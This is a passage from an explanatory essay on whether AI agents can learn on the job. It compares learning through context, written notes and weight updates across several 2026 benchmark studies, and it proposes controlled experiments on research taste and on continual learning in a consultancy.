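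During pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model makes no choices, because its predictions don't affect which text it sees next. The researchers argue that later training mostly refines what the model learned in pretraining. They conclude that a model would have to start making choices much earlier in its training to have real taste.

They also deny that the lack of verifiable rewards is the main bottleneck. Writers, for instance, develop taste from patchy and contradictory reactions. They form their own sense of what is good and use it to judge each draft, so outside feedback only has to keep that sense from drifting. A model might learn to judge its own work in the same way.

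In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein paired kittens so that one walked around while its movements carried the other past similar sights in a small basket. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. This supports the idea that control matters for learning coordination, but coordinating movement is very different from making a judgment such as which research topic to choose.

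There is also evidence against this account. Models got better at predicting citations and journal decisions without choosing any projects, and Pan and colleagues improved a model's choices by training it on records of past attempts. Defenders of the account can reply that the models in those tests were given the options, whereas great taste includes thinking of an option that everyone else has dismissed.

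Researchers could run a version of the kitten experiment on models. One copy would choose its own research projects and train on the results, while another would train for the same amount of time on complete records of those projects. Both would then propose directions for new problems, and people would carry out the proposals. If the first copy did clearly better, control over the projects would matter, but if both did equally well, records would be enough. Repeating the experiment with rarer and less accurate scores would test whether the bottleneck is a lack of verifiable rewards. It would be if taste improved only when the scores were frequent and accurate.

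### Context, notes and weights

An agent can already keep some of what it learns at work. The simplest method is to leave earlier work in its context, the text a model reads before it answers. This needs no training, but the space is limited. If a consultant says and hears about 25,000 words a day, her conversations would fill a context of a million tokens in about a month. Software can instead save short notes and retrieve them when they seem relevant. A developer can also update the model's weights during use, which takes up no context but takes more computation. Learning one task this way can also damage performance on others.

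*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through context with learning through weight updates in a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one program or repairing queries to one database. It tried each task 16 times before learning anything from it, and only those attempts counted, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

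Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts and their results in context raised this to 49.4%, using the best of four rules for what to keep. Also training the weights with reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain came from remembering past attempts.

It also led the model to look fewer things up, presumably because it had already learned them, and often to skip inspecting the current problem or checking its work. A consultant makes the same mistake if she assumes a new client will react like the last one. Reinforcement learning partly restored the checks.

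But a real consultant can't try the same call 16 times. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates an agent's weights from single attempts during use. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, the paper found that weight updates worked better than context on an instruction-following task, so the better method may depend on the task.

Written notes have produced mixed results. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested them with an AI agent handling 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted every request four times. With Mistral Large, notes based only on whether each attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the original. When the agent received the correct steps after each failure, notes based on those steps raised the rate to 2.6 times the original.

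The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and repeating the same requests made the notes unusually useful. Even so, the notes often weren't enough. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.7% over the four rounds, compared with 24.8% without memory. If it also scored 24.8% in the first round, it averaged only about 45% in the other three, even though it had by then received the correct steps for the requests it had failed.

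An agent that keeps its history often does as well as one that writes notes. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance and healthcare. Averaged over GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, the score was about 0.47 out of 1 when the agent started each task afresh. It rose to about 0.57 both when the agent kept its history and feedback and when it maintained a written library of skills. Some of the gain may have come from learning the form of answer the test required. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on short exact answers rose from 0.32 to 0.86.

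Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that keeping recent history worked better than using systems designed to manage memory. Every existing memory method tested in *XferAgent* (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna do worse on a set of research questions than it did with no memory. The paper's own method improved the score by only about 12 questions out of 301. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a finding that when a model repeatedly condenses its notes, they help at first but later do more harm than good.

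Notes may fail as ConceptNet's short links did, by leaving out the circumstances. "Phone the client as soon as a delay seems likely" might be excellent advice about one client, but if the note doesn't name her, the agent will apply it to every client.

### Improving over weeks

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, revising after feedback typically added about five percentage points.

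These scores may make the agents look worse than they are. An assignment has 27 requirements on average, and an agent that misses even one fails the assignment. An agent that met each requirement 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of assignments if its mistakes were independent. The AI grader agreed with people on about 97% of requirements, so it could wrongly fail a good deal of sound work.

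The scores also don't isolate the effect of learning. When Opus 5 reached the second assignment in a task, it passed that assignment 66% of the time. For the third, fourth and fifth assignments, the equivalent pass rates were 69%, 85% and 70%. The higher rates could reflect experience, or the harder tasks may have dropped out by then. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agent again and wipe its memory before each task, a comparison the paper suggests but doesn't report.

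*The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested agents in 50 simulated situations that a new employee might face, each with two to six tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a success rate of 35%. Most of the models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

No published study seems to have followed one agent for weeks in a real job and measured whether it improved. Project Vend lasted about a month, but its later success came with newer models and better procedures, so it can't show that one agent learned from experience.

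A consultancy could run such a test for three months with two agents that use the same model. It would assign incoming work to them at random, let one keep everything it learned, and erase the other's memory every night. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had done the work would count the corrections it needed. If the agent with a memory kept improving until it needed no more correction than an experienced colleague, Patel's doubts about the near future would look too strong. If that agent stopped improving after the first week, it would probably have learned where the files are and whom to ask, but not when to call a client.
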